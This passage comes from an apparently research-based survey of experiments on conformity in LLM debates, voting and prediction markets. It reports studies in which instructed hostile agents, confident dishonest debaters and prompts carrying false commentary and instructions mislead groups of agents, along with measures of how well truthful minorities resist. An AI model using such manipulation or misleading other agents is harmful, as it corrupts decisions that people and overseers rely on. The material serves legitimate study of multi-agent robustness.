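| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 10.9% | 8.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic | 12.9% | 18.9% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
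| Ministral-3-8B, academic | 14.8% | 17.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, academic | 21.4% | 15.8% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Self-correction did at least as well as debate in every comparison, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

The most striking figure, Ministral's 70%, is poor evidence of conformity. Agents following the majority would have agreed more after debate, but the average share giving the most common answer was lower in debate (42%) than in self-correction (55%). Bertalanič and Fortuna also had some teams read reasoning about unrelated problems, which alone lowered Ministral's accuracy from 48.3% to 31.3%, more than half of the drop seen in debate. Ministral's responses in debate also appear to have averaged about 338 tokens, close to the limit of 350, so some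 may have been cut off before the final answer.

In many cases, at least one agent had the right answer at the end but the vote chose another. Always choosing the right answer when an agent had it would have raised accuracy by 5.7 to 32.3 percentage points. Across the six rows of Bertalanič and Fortuna's table, this loss tended to be smaller where agents copied the most common answer more (the correlation is about −0.6), although they conclude that such copying best predicts the loss. Ministral copied least on mathematics and lost the most correct answers in the vote. The size of the loss also partly reflects luck, because when ten agents disagree over four options, one of them may well pick the right one by chance.

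### Agents with the answer in front of them

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) studied agents that judged whether a student's solution was right. Each agent had the correct answer or a worked solution for comparison, which should have made a correct verdict easy to defend. In one test, three copies of the small model Qwen3-4B each gave a verdict and then criticised one another's reasoning for up to five rounds. When the copies disagreed at first, the correct agent gave way in 35 to 40% of cases.

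The debates reached 87.04% accuracy, compared with 87.81% for a single copy working alone. The loss was under one point, so either initial disagreements were rare or wrong agents switched to the correct answer often enough to offset most of the damage. In voting without discussion, the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points, because the top judges made largely the same mistakes.

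Laddha and colleagues think that a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives agents too little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can spread without any agent seriously arguing against it. They also note that randomness played a part, because they ran the three copies at different temperatures, and the copies at higher temperatures sometimes changed a correct verdict for no apparent reason.

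### Separating conformity from second thoughts

An agent may change its answer because others disagree or just because it was asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from a harder version of MMLU. On the 1,040 disputed questions that could be analysed, each copy then answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the other copies' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

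Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to another agent's answer after seeing it. By this definition, 29% of the otherwise stable agents conformed. Of the 960 conforming changes, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, 349 did the reverse, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

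Counting every switch from a correct answer to another copy's wrong one would overstate the harm done by conformity. The copies began with 1,918 correct answers on the disputed questions. After seeing the others' answers, they replaced 501 of them, or 26%, with a wrong answer that another copy had given. But in 206 of those cases, the agent had also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. Among the 1,466 correct agents that kept their answers when reconsidering alone, 20% switched to another copy's wrong answer.

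The same adjustment could greatly change the results of the earlier studies. If it applied in full to the agents in SLMJury, the 35 to 40% would fall to between 21 and 24%. This is only an illustration, because how often models change their answers when asked again varies widely, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same test. It also depends on the wording of the request. On another test, GPT-4o changed 17% of its answers when asked to reconsider and 9% when asked to answer again.

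The right-to-wrong changes that Wynn and colleagues report need the same check, because their agents never reconsidered alone. Wu and colleagues' results need it for changes in both directions. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 17% to 69% came from discussion, or how many agents in a wrong majority would have corrected themselves alone.

### Why fair persuasion still leaves the minority behind

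GPT-4o agents were, if anything, more likely to switch from a wrong answer to a right one than the reverse. After adjusting for how many other copies supported an agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that seeing the others' answers led 24% of correct agents to adopt a wrong answer. When at least one other copy had the right answer, seeing the others' answers led 33% of wrong agents to adopt it.

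But half of the stable agents that were wrong had no correct agent to learn from, and only 11% faced a correct majority. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues chose answers and showed them to GPT-4o as if they came from four peers.

| Correct answers among the four peers | GPT-4o's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

One correct peer against three wrong ones made a real difference, but a second correct peer made a much larger one. This resembles the "truth-supported wins" rule that psychologists found in human groups answering questions without an easy proof.

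Seeing the reasoning as well as the answers led more agents to change their answers but didn't improve the group's decision. Of the 487 agents that changed their answers only after reading the reasoning, 146 corrected a mistake and 166 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The majority vote across all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time whether the copies reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning. Reading the reasoning corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

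Bad arguments can also persuade models. Hao and colleagues showed models a wrong answer on cases where GPT-4o seemed easily misled. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64% of the time when it was given alone and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible but false explanation. The same explanations raised the rate from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. GPT-4o was also more likely to adopt a wrong answer padded with text that did nothing to solve the problem than one merely asserted to be correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to do so, which suggests that some models are better at detecting empty arguments.

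### The cost of making agents stubborn

Hao and colleagues told the 20% of agents most likely to follow others to trust their own reasoning. The instruction reduced harmful changes by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. When the researchers used the answer key to give the instruction only to stable agents that were already right, accuracy rose by 14.6 points among those most at risk of giving way.

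*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) finds the same trade-off when a model faces a unanimous group. It measures how often models keep a right answer when the group is wrong, and how often they accept the group's right answer when they are wrong. Instructions that made models more likely to keep right answers also made them less likely to accept right answers from the group. A model that has only its own answer and the group's can favor one or the other, but it has no way of knowing when to favor which.

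Making every agent more stubborn therefore does little to help a truthful minority. Its members would hold out longer, but the majority would also be harder to persuade.

### Recovering the minority after the vote

A correct agent that keeps its answer to the end of a debate can still lose the vote. In He and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated for two rounds, after which 686 two-to-one splits remained. The dissenter was correct in 175 of them, a count that excludes correct agents that had already given up their answers during the debate. Majority voting was right on 74.3% of all the questions. Siding with the dissenter in exactly those 175 cases would have raised this to 84.3%.

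Dissenters were wrong about three times as often as they were right, so overturning the vote is worthwhile only if the evidence from the debate favours the dissenter by at least about 3 to 1.

He and colleagues first had GPT-4o read each debate and rule on it. It sided with the dissenter in 40% of the splits where the dissenter was right and 18% of those where the dissenter was wrong. That ratio of 2.2 to 1 is better than guessing, but GPT-4o still corrected only 70 group answers while changing 94 correct ones to wrong ones, which lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points.

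They then trained a classifier, a small statistical program that combines many simple decision rules. It used 22 features of each debate, such as how often agents changed their minds, whether the dissenter kept offering new arguments, and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. The classifier overturned a vote only when its estimated probability that the dissenter was right exceeded a threshold. It overturned the vote in favor of 22% of the correct dissenters but fewer than 2% of the wrong ones. This corrected 39 answers and made 9 correct answers wrong, so 81.2% of its interventions were right. Overall accuracy rose to 76.0%.

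The classifier did best on arithmetic, where it recovered 11 of the 16 correct dissenters without spoiling any other answers. On everyday reasoning, the dissenter was right almost half the time, but the classifier recovered only 3 of 54 correct dissenters and spoiled 2 other answers. When a dissenter finds an error in a calculation, the error is clear from the debate, whereas on everyday questions both sides can sound reasonable.

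The gain of 1.7 points is probably somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of the six tests using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. A single threshold for all six would have gained 1.1 points, and they chose even that one after seeing the results. Some of the tests were also very small. One had only 33 splits, so a few decisions could change its result.

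Eight of the 22 features were also GPT-4o's assessments of the arguments, so the classifier was not independent of language models. But it did not depend heavily on those features. Without them, it corrected 32 answers, changed 7 from right to wrong, and gained 1.4 points.

He and colleagues blame GPT-4o's failure as a judge on mistakes it shares with the debaters. That may be part of the reason, but the comparison also favoured the classifier. The classifier had learned from past debates how rarely dissenters are right, and it intervened only when it was confident. A judge that could leave the vote unchanged unless it was nearly certain might have done less harm.

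Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, also find signs of correctness in the course of a debate. They scored how well agents responded to one another and justified changing their minds, using a language model to rate the justifications. The scores indicated correctness especially well in debates where the group moved from a wrong majority to the right answer.

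### Would stronger models hold out?

Most of these debates used small or old models. The most capable debaters were probably GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in Wu and colleagues' study, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, in Hao and colleagues' study. None is close in capability to the leading models of late 2026.

Stronger models may do better. In the logic puzzles, the two stronger models left a wrong majority eight to ten times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But the improvement is not always large. When Hao and colleagues set GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus against a wrong majority of three to one in about 14,000 cases, Qwen3-Plus was only 2.1 percentage points less likely than GPT-4o to abandon a correct answer.

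Size alone does not seem to protect a model either. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), 8% of agents running on Qwen3.5-4B gave in to the majority, compared with 39% of those running on the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. The figures were 25% for a Gemma model and 90% for a Llama model, although the comparison is rough.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six much stronger models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled the blank in a sentence 100 times, to measure how often it chose each word. It then chose between words after reading invented answers from up to ten other participants, who all picked the word it had chosen less often.

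All six models moved towards the group. With ten participants, a word the model already sometimes used gained 49 percentage points on average. A word it had never used gained 30 points if its meaning was close to that of the model's favourite, and almost nothing if its meaning was very different. For words the models already used, the average gain ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single invented participant produced a gain of 22 points.

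These sentences had no single right answer, so following the group was not necessarily a mistake, and the participants gave no reasons. By inference, a strong model would probably resist a majority whose answer was absurd, but it might still accept a plausible mistake, such as overlooking the food in the party problem. Testing this would require a debate between current models on questions with known answers, in which one model starts out right and the researchers also measure how often it changes its answer when working alone.

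## Experiments: AI agents in prediction markets

In a prediction market, unlike in a plain vote, a correct agent's influence depends on how much money it has and how much it costs to move the price.

### What it costs to move a price

Many prediction markets use an automated market maker, a program that sells contracts to anyone at a price it calculates. Traders then don't have to find someone to trade with. The usual formula is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders hold q₁ contracts on one answer and q₂ on the other, the rule's cost function is

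C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

and a contract on the first answer costs

p = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The number *b* sets how much money it takes to move the price, and doubling *b* doubles the cost of any given move.

Suppose *b* is 100 and nobody has bought anything yet. Each answer then costs 50 cents, and C is 100 × ln 2, or $69. Buying 110 contracts on the first answer raises C to $139, so the trader pays about $69, and that answer's price rises to 75 cents. If the answer is right, the contracts pay $110 and the trader gains $41. A trader who cares only about the expected profit from this purchase should keep buying until the price equals the probability it assigns to the answer.

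The table shows what it costs to raise the price of the right answer from different starting points.

| Price move | Contracts bought | Cost | Profit at settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent to 50 cents | 460 | $68 | $391 |
| 10 cents to 50 cents | 220 | $59 | $161 |
| 50 cents to 75 cents | 110 | $69 | $41 |
| 75 cents to 99 cents | 350 | $322 | $28 |

A trader never needs more than about $69 to bring the price of a wrong answer back down to 50 cents, however high it has risen, because contracts on an unpopular answer cost so little. Raising the price of the right answer far above 50 cents costs much more and earns much less. The mistaken traders can also push the price back, so a truthful minority needs enough money to keep buying in response.

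### Three traders who each know part of the answer

Galanis used this rule, with *b* set to 100 and £1,000 for each trader, to test whether AI agents can learn from one another's trades. Three agents took turns trading on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. The answer depended on whether sales were high in each of three countries. Each agent knew only part of this, but together they always knew enough to work out the answer.

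The first wave had 1,772 markets and used eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Level | The answer is yes if sales are high in | Each agent knows about | Actual sales | Median probability on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two countries | one country | all high | almost 1 |
| Medium | all three | one country | high, high, low | almost 1 |
| Hard | all three | one country | all high | 0.73 |
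| Hardest | exactly two | two countries | all high | 0.5 |

At the hard level, the first agent knows that sales are high in one country, and each of the other two countries has an even chance of high sales, so it should set the price at 25 cents. The second agent can infer the first one's information from that price and should raise it to 50 cents. The third should then raise it to $1.

At the hardest level, the agents have to learn from a price that does not move. The first agent sees high sales in countries B and C, knows nothing about A, and sets the price at 50 cents. The others can infer that B and C are not both low, since the first agent would then have set the price at zero. The second agent sees high sales in A and C and leaves the price unchanged. The third sees high sales in A and B. If sales in C were low, the second agent could have worked out that exactly two countries had high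 sales and raised the price to $1. It did not, so sales in C must be high too, and the answer is no. Few teams solved this, although the problem is a version of a well-known logic puzzle that the models could describe when asked.

The medium level is the closest to a truthful minority of one. The third agent knows that sales in its own country are low, which settles the question regardless of what the others know. It has enough money to push the price almost to zero. But the other two are only uncertain, so the experiment does not show whether the informed agent could overcome two agents that were confidently wrong.

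Markets with six or nine rounds of trading were no more accurate than markets with three. Letting the agents post public comments did not improve accuracy either, perhaps because they often withheld what they knew. The agents were most open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible last rounds of a market, even when they knew the market would run for nine rounds. Galanis takes this as a sign that they were not planning ahead.

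In another 1,728 markets, the agents first read a summary of what had affected accuracy and profits in the first wave. The summary did not detectably improve accuracy, and the agents became more secretive. They received general lessons rather than their own records, and their budgets did not depend on past results, so the experiment does not test whether a group should give more weight to agents that have been right before.

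Profits on a single question would be a poor guide to which agents deserve that weight. An agent that trades first at the hard level and correctly sets the price at 25 cents loses £64 on average, because the answer turns out to be yes. An overseer who cut the agent's budget after that loss would make the same mistake as Shleifer and Vishny's investors.

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the medium level, every market ended within 10 cents of the correct price, compared with 69% in the first wave. At the hardest level, the newer models mainly became less confident.

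| Final price at the hardest level | All first-wave teams | Four most capable first-wave teams | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 cents of the truth | 19% | 22% | 17% |
| Within 10 cents of the wrong answer | 30% | 9% | 10% |
| Within 10 cents of 50 cents | 38% | 56% | 66% |

With the newer models, an overseer would be less likely to act on a wrong price but would usually learn nothing from the market. Models released since April may do better.

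Models may find it easier to combine facts they can read than to infer them from prices. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 two clues that were useless separately but together answered a question. When one agent saw both, its answers captured about 90% of the available information. This problem was simpler than Galanis's hardest level, so the comparison is only suggestive.

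### Copies of one model

Galanis's agents failed when they could not work out what the others knew. Copies of one model tend to know the same things and make the same mistakes, which is a different problem. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran markets with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Each question came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and had one right and one wrong answer. The copies traded in random order for three rounds per question.

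The errors of honest copies had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were only about as informative as 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding copies did not improve accuracy. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right on 67.6%, 68.0%, 66.0% and 69.6% of the questions, while a single copy was right on 70.2%. Across four model families, error correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

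Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model from before and after preference training, and they trace much of this correlation to that step. In preference training, developers train a model to favour whichever of two answers people or another model preferred.

| Model | Error correlation, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56, then 0.80 | 64.4%, then 66.7% |
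| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47, then 0.75 | 67.9%, then 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18, then 0.64 | 54.3%, then 58.8% |

This is good evidence that preference training makes copies of a model more alike. The Princeton result is the weakest, because that model was barely better than a coin toss before the training. The individual models became more accurate in all three cases. The correlation between copies partly measures how consistently a model answers. A model that always gave the same answer would have a correlation of 1 however accurate it was, and extra copies of it would be useless. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, with little change in accuracy.

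Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### One honest trader against nine hostile ones

Begin and colleagues then replaced some of the honest copies with hostile ones, which they told to identify the truth and bet against it. For comparison, they ran debates in which the hostile copies argued for the wrong answer. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

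| Honest and hostile agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% ± 5.2 | 74.0% ± 2.3 |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% ± 6.7 | 67.3% ± 4.7 |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% ± 2.7 | 50.0% ± 11.3 |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% ± 5.7 | 44.0% ± 4.5 |

Debate did better when most agents were honest, and the market did better when most were hostile. A likely reason is that debaters read one another's reasoning, while traders see only a price. If nine of the ten agents are honest, one agent's good explanation can correct another's mistake. If nine are hostile, the honest agent reads nine misleading arguments, and nine of the ten final answers come from agents trying to be wrong.

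In the market, betting against the truth costs money. Each trader started with $100 and carried its gains and losses across 50 questions. It spent a fraction of its money equal to its confidence in an answer minus that answer's current price. Suppose an honest trader is 95% confident in the right answer, which costs 50 cents. It spends $45 and raises the price to 68 cents. An equally confident hostile trader then spends $63 on the wrong answer, lowering the right answer's price to 36 cents. One hostile trader can therefore outweigh an honest one on the first question. But after settlement the honest trader has $131 and the hostile one has $37, which gives the honest trader far more influence on the next question.

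This would explain why the market was about equally accurate with five, two or one honest traders. But Begin and colleagues did not run a version that reset everyone's money after each question, so the explanation is untested. The honest copies were also wrong on about three questions in ten and lost heavily on those, which may be one reason the market's accuracy stayed below 60%. An overseer who could identify the honest agent would have done better to ask that agent alone than to rely on the market.

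The hostile agents were also less effective than their instructions suggest. If they had always bet against the answer an honest copy would give, their errors should have correlated at about −0.7 with the honest copies' errors. The measured correlation was −0.33, so they must often have backed the right answer.

The evidence is thin. Each market figure comes from five trials of 50 questions and each debate figure from three. The confidence intervals overlap in every row of the table except the last, so only the market's lead with nine hostile agents is clear. In another test on TruthfulQA, a single copy of the model initially answered 76.4% of questions correctly, rather than 70.2%, so even the 74.0% for debate may not improve on one agent. The results might also differ for larger models or for markets on questions with more than two answers.

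Begin and colleagues also tested hostile traders that skipped a bet whenever the right answer already cost more than 65 cents. Accuracy rose to 75.2% with one honest trader and 77.2% with two. Begin and colleagues attribute this to the high cost of overturning a confident price, but with *b* at 100, bringing a price of 99 cents back to 50 costs only $68.

A simpler explanation is the skipping rule. The experimenters' program decided when hostile traders would skip a question, and by the experimenters' description it based that decision on the price of the true answer. It therefore removed hostile traders when the market already favored the true answer and kept them when the market favored a wrong answer or none. On the questions where they stayed, the model was probably more likely to be wrong, so betting against its own belief could move the price toward the true answer. Real opponents would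 have no reason to follow such a rule.

### Accurate traders with a shared source of error

Honest traders can also mislead a market if they all rely on the same bad information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in one asset whose true value started at $100, rose to $120 and then fell to $90. Some traders were language models that received an estimate of the value, and the rest traded at random.

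When the estimate was accurate, the models behaved like textbook arbitrageurs. The price followed the true value more closely each time Ross and colleagues replaced more of the random traders with models. Even a minority of models helped, but the random traders made independent mistakes, which tended to cancel out. De Long and colleagues' noise traders all make the same mistake, so they would have been harder to correct.

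Ross and colleagues then added eight pieces of commentary to every model's prompt in every round, each containing the false claim that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower figure. When models made up the whole market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the commentary was neutral, but with the false commentary this fell to 68% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

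The commentary included an instruction, so the models may have been partly obeying it rather than misjudging the evidence. They also had no independent way to check the estimate. But deployed agents often read the same news and follow similar instructions, and using several model families would not help if they all believed the same false report.

In a separate test of seven models, the more capable ones traded more alike, even after Ross and colleagues removed the part of their trading that responded to the gap between price and value. The 21 pairs compared all come from the same seven models, so the result is less certain than it would be with 21 independent pairs. Models that trade alike are also not necessarily mistaken.

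### Waiting for settlement

The false commentary would matter less if the models could wait for the truth to come out and had a reason to do so. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) tested how the wait affects AI traders. Ten copies of GPT-5.2 each received $10,000 and private evidence about an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. Maresca told them the question would settle in either four days or two years. Money they did not spend on contracts could earn a return elsewhere, such as a risk-free 8% over two years.

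| Settlement | Wealth held in contracts at the end | Average error in the final price |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 74.9% | 2.0 cents |
| 2 years | 16.9% | 2.8 cents |
| 2 years, with interest paid on contracts | 61.6% | 2.1 cents |

The longer wait drove most of the money out of the market but added only 0.72 cents to the error before rounding. A theoretical model that Maresca adapted to this market had predicted an increase of about 6 cents. Trading volume fell by only 11%, which may help explain the difference. Paying interest on contracts removed about 83% of the extra error.

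This is direct evidence that AI traders commit less money when settlement is far away. It is weaker evidence about a truthful minority, because all ten traders had good evidence and none were moving the price the wrong way. If a mistaken majority had also been trading, the loss of informed money might have done more harm, or it might have done little because the long wait would discourage the mistaken traders too. The two-year wait was only described in the prompt, so the experiment could not test what happens to an agent whose overseer loses patience during the wait.

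Frequent settlement moved nearly all the money to the best-informed agent in a market that Qian ran with Claude Opus 4.8. Three agents observed the same fact, one perfectly and the others through sensors that were wrong 10% and 25% of the time. In each of 40 rounds they put money into a pool, which the winners shared. The agent with perfect information ended with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs, as the theory of accurate bettors predicts.

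But even agents with good information were sometimes ruined. In another market, two agents received identical information and should have ended equally rich, yet their final wealth differed widely in two of the four runs that Qian could score. The agents tended to bet everything, so one unlucky bet could permanently eliminate an agent. A truthful minority that is usually right therefore needs to keep some money in reserve.

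### Replacing bets with arguments

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) built a system closer to the forum proposal *AI safety via market making*. One copy of a model acts as the market maker and states the probability that a claim is true. A second copy, the trader, writes whatever argument it thinks will change that probability most. The market maker then gives a new estimate, and the two repeat this until three estimates in a row lie within 20 percentage points of one another or the market maker has given ten estimates.

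Gho and colleagues compared the market's final answer with the market maker's first answer on five tests, which covered common misconceptions, everyday knowledge and moral judgement. The Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the test. The GPT and Llama models gained 2.7 and 5.0 points on TruthfulQA, gained at most about 2 points on three other tests, and lost about a point on questions of justice. Medium-sized models tended to gain most. Qwen 8B improved by 11 to 18 points, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B got slightly worse on four of the five tests.

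The market maker's first answer is a weak baseline, because the market maker might also have improved it by reconsidering alone. Gho and colleagues report accuracy up to 8 points higher with the market than with debate, but debate sometimes improved accuracy more from its own starting point.

The system also lacks the features that make a market useful to a truthful minority. Nobody stakes money, so a trader that has misled the market maker has just as much influence the next time. A trader's goal is to move the estimate, whether or not its argument is true. Gho and colleagues did not test deliberately deceptive traders.

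### Which market limits have researchers tested?

Researchers have directly tested only one of the three limits from financial economics with AI agents, the horizon, in Maresca's experiment. None of these studies varied the informed minority's money while keeping the majority wrong, or had investors withdraw funds after early losses. Experimenters could easily test the effect of capital in Begin and colleagues' market by starting the honest agent with $10 in some runs and $1,000 in others, and resetting all budgets after each question.

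None of the experiments tested whether informed AI traders wait for one another. Bubbles occur in some markets of AI traders. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), prices rose above the asset's fundamental value in the early rounds and later fell. *Machine Spirits* (2026) used groups of six agents that forecast prices for 50 periods. According to Galanis, the agents' behaviour ranged from settling on the fundamental value to producing speculative bubbles, and advanced models exploited less sophisticated ones. But a bubble alone does not show that traders were waiting for one another, as they do in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, because the traders may not have recognised the bubble.

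Synchronization risk may also matter less under the logarithmic scoring rule. Every purchase moves the price, so informed traders do not need to reach a threshold together. An agent that holds its contracts until settlement receives the same payment no matter when the others trade. Coordination would matter more if agents had to sell before settlement, or if an overseer reacted only when the price crossed a set level.

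## Experiments: organised opponents and committed minorities

Informed traders can fail because none of them knows when the others will act, a problem that opponents avoid when they all follow the same instructions. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much damage such opponents do. One agent made the final decision after reading short answers from five peers. Some peers had instructions to defend the same wrong answer with a plausible reason, while the rest tried to solve the problem. In the main test, all six agents were copies of one model.

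### Outnumbering the honest peers

The table shows how often the deciding agent was right on two tests. BBQ, a test of social bias, consists of questions about short written scenes. In half of the questions the text gives the answer, and in the other half the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. MMLU-Pro consists of hard academic questions with ten options.

| Opponents among the five peers | GPT-4o, BBQ | GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.5 Haiku, MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 12B, MMLU-Pro |
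|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 61% | 58% | 42% |
| 1 | 97% | 59% | 57% | 41% |
| 2 | 96% | 57% | 54% | 37% |
| 3 | 79% | 49% | 39% | 23% |
| 4 | 49% | 36% | 27% | 11% |
| 5 | 33% | 25% | 20% | 0.5% |

One or two opponents did little harm, but accuracy fell sharply once opponents were a majority of the peers. GPT-4o rarely gets BBQ questions wrong on its own, so the honest peers were nearly always right there. Replacing one of five opponents with an honest peer raised the decider's accuracy on BBQ from 33% to 49%, and replacing a second raised it to 79%, although honest peers were still a minority. The second honest peer helped more than the first, as the second correct peer did in Hao and colleagues' test.

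These figures probably overstate how easily a group can mislead an agent that is free to reason independently. The prompt told the decider to base its answer on the other agents' responses and not to explain its reasoning, so an agent that copied the majority was partly following instructions.

Reasoning before answering helped in some cases. Ko and colleagues also used o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length, as the decider, with copies of GPT-4o as its peers. On BBQ questions about race where the text gave the answer, o4-mini was right 83% of the time against four opponents, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. Where the text left the answer open, o4-mini was right 55% of the time and GPT-4o 47%. An agent seems better able to resist its opponents when it can point to a sentence in the text than when it has to insist that the evidence is missing.

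*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) studied the same question from the minority's side. It tested 12 models against seven peers and varied how many of the peers were allies, meaning they opposed the wrong answer. The table shows how often the models still adopted that answer.

| Allies among the seven peers | Small models | Medium models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
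| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

In Asch's experiments, a single ally removed most of people's conformity. Small and medium models hardly benefited from allies until those allies were close to a majority, as if the models were responding mainly to the vote count. Large models rarely conformed even without allies, and each additional ally reduced their conformity further. This is encouraging for groups of capable agents, but there were only four large models and two small ones.

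### Abler opponents and longer arguments

Opponents running on a better model were more persuasive, even though the decider wasn't told which model wrote each answer. As the decider facing three opponents, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30% on MMLU-Pro when the opponents were copies of itself and 23% when they ran on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. When Qwen2.5-14B was the decider, it scored 31% against copies of itself and 37% against the smaller model.

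Resistance did not depend only on ability. Qwen2.5-14B was slightly more accurate against opponents running on GPT-4o (35%) than against copies of itself (31%). An agent may be more easily persuaded by arguments that resemble what it would have written. If so, it would find a mistaken majority made up of its own copies especially hard to resist.

Ko and colleagues had a single opponent write three paragraphs instead of one sentence, while the honest peers still wrote one sentence each. The longer response lowered accuracy mainly on BBQ questions whose text gave the answer, where Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 81% to 72% for gender and from 91% to 81% for race. Its accuracy barely changed on BBQ questions with no stated answer and fell by less than two points on MMLU-Pro.

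Ko and colleagues found that adding paragraphs to a wrong argument lowered accuracy by about 10 points, while adding a second opponent who wrote one sentence lowered it by 16 and 18 points on the same questions. The longer argument had the smaller effect, though they suggest that a long argument can be as disruptive as additional opponents. They lengthened only wrong arguments, so the experiment does not show whether a truthful minority would gain as much by writing more.

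### One persuasive agent in a debate

A single opponent did little harm in most of these tests, but it could speak only once, and only to the decider. In a group debate, an opponent can also persuade the other agents, who then repeat its answer. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) placed one dishonest agent in such debates and had it argue coherently and confidently for wrong answers. The agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%.

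Adding agents, rounds or simple warnings in the prompt did not reliably help. Some techniques that normally improve a model's answers, such as letting it look up supporting material, could make the false arguments more credible. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) had already found that one opponent could cut accuracy by up to 30%, and that more agents or rounds made little difference. This fits Estornell and Liu's theory of repeated answers, since each agent the opponent persuades repeats the same wrong answer.

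An honest agent can also have this effect. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes debates in which three models identified plant diseases from photographs. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, and Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as the reason for changing its own verdict. Grok had this influence even though it was among the least accurate of the three.

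### How a small group can change a convention

Firmness can also help a minority. A committed minority is a set of agents that never change position, whatever the others say. Critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that flips a group's consensus. Researchers usually measure it with the naming game, in which a population has to agree on a name for something without central direction.

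*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) runs the game with language models. In each interaction, two randomly drawn agents each choose a name without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers its last few interactions but does not know that it belongs to a larger population. After a while, all the agents use the same name. The researchers then add agents that always use a different one.

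An invented rule shows why there is a threshold. Suppose that agents in a very large population adopt the new name only if at least three of their last five partners used it. If *p* is the committed share, the share *x* that uses the new name settles where

x = p + (1 − p) × F(x)

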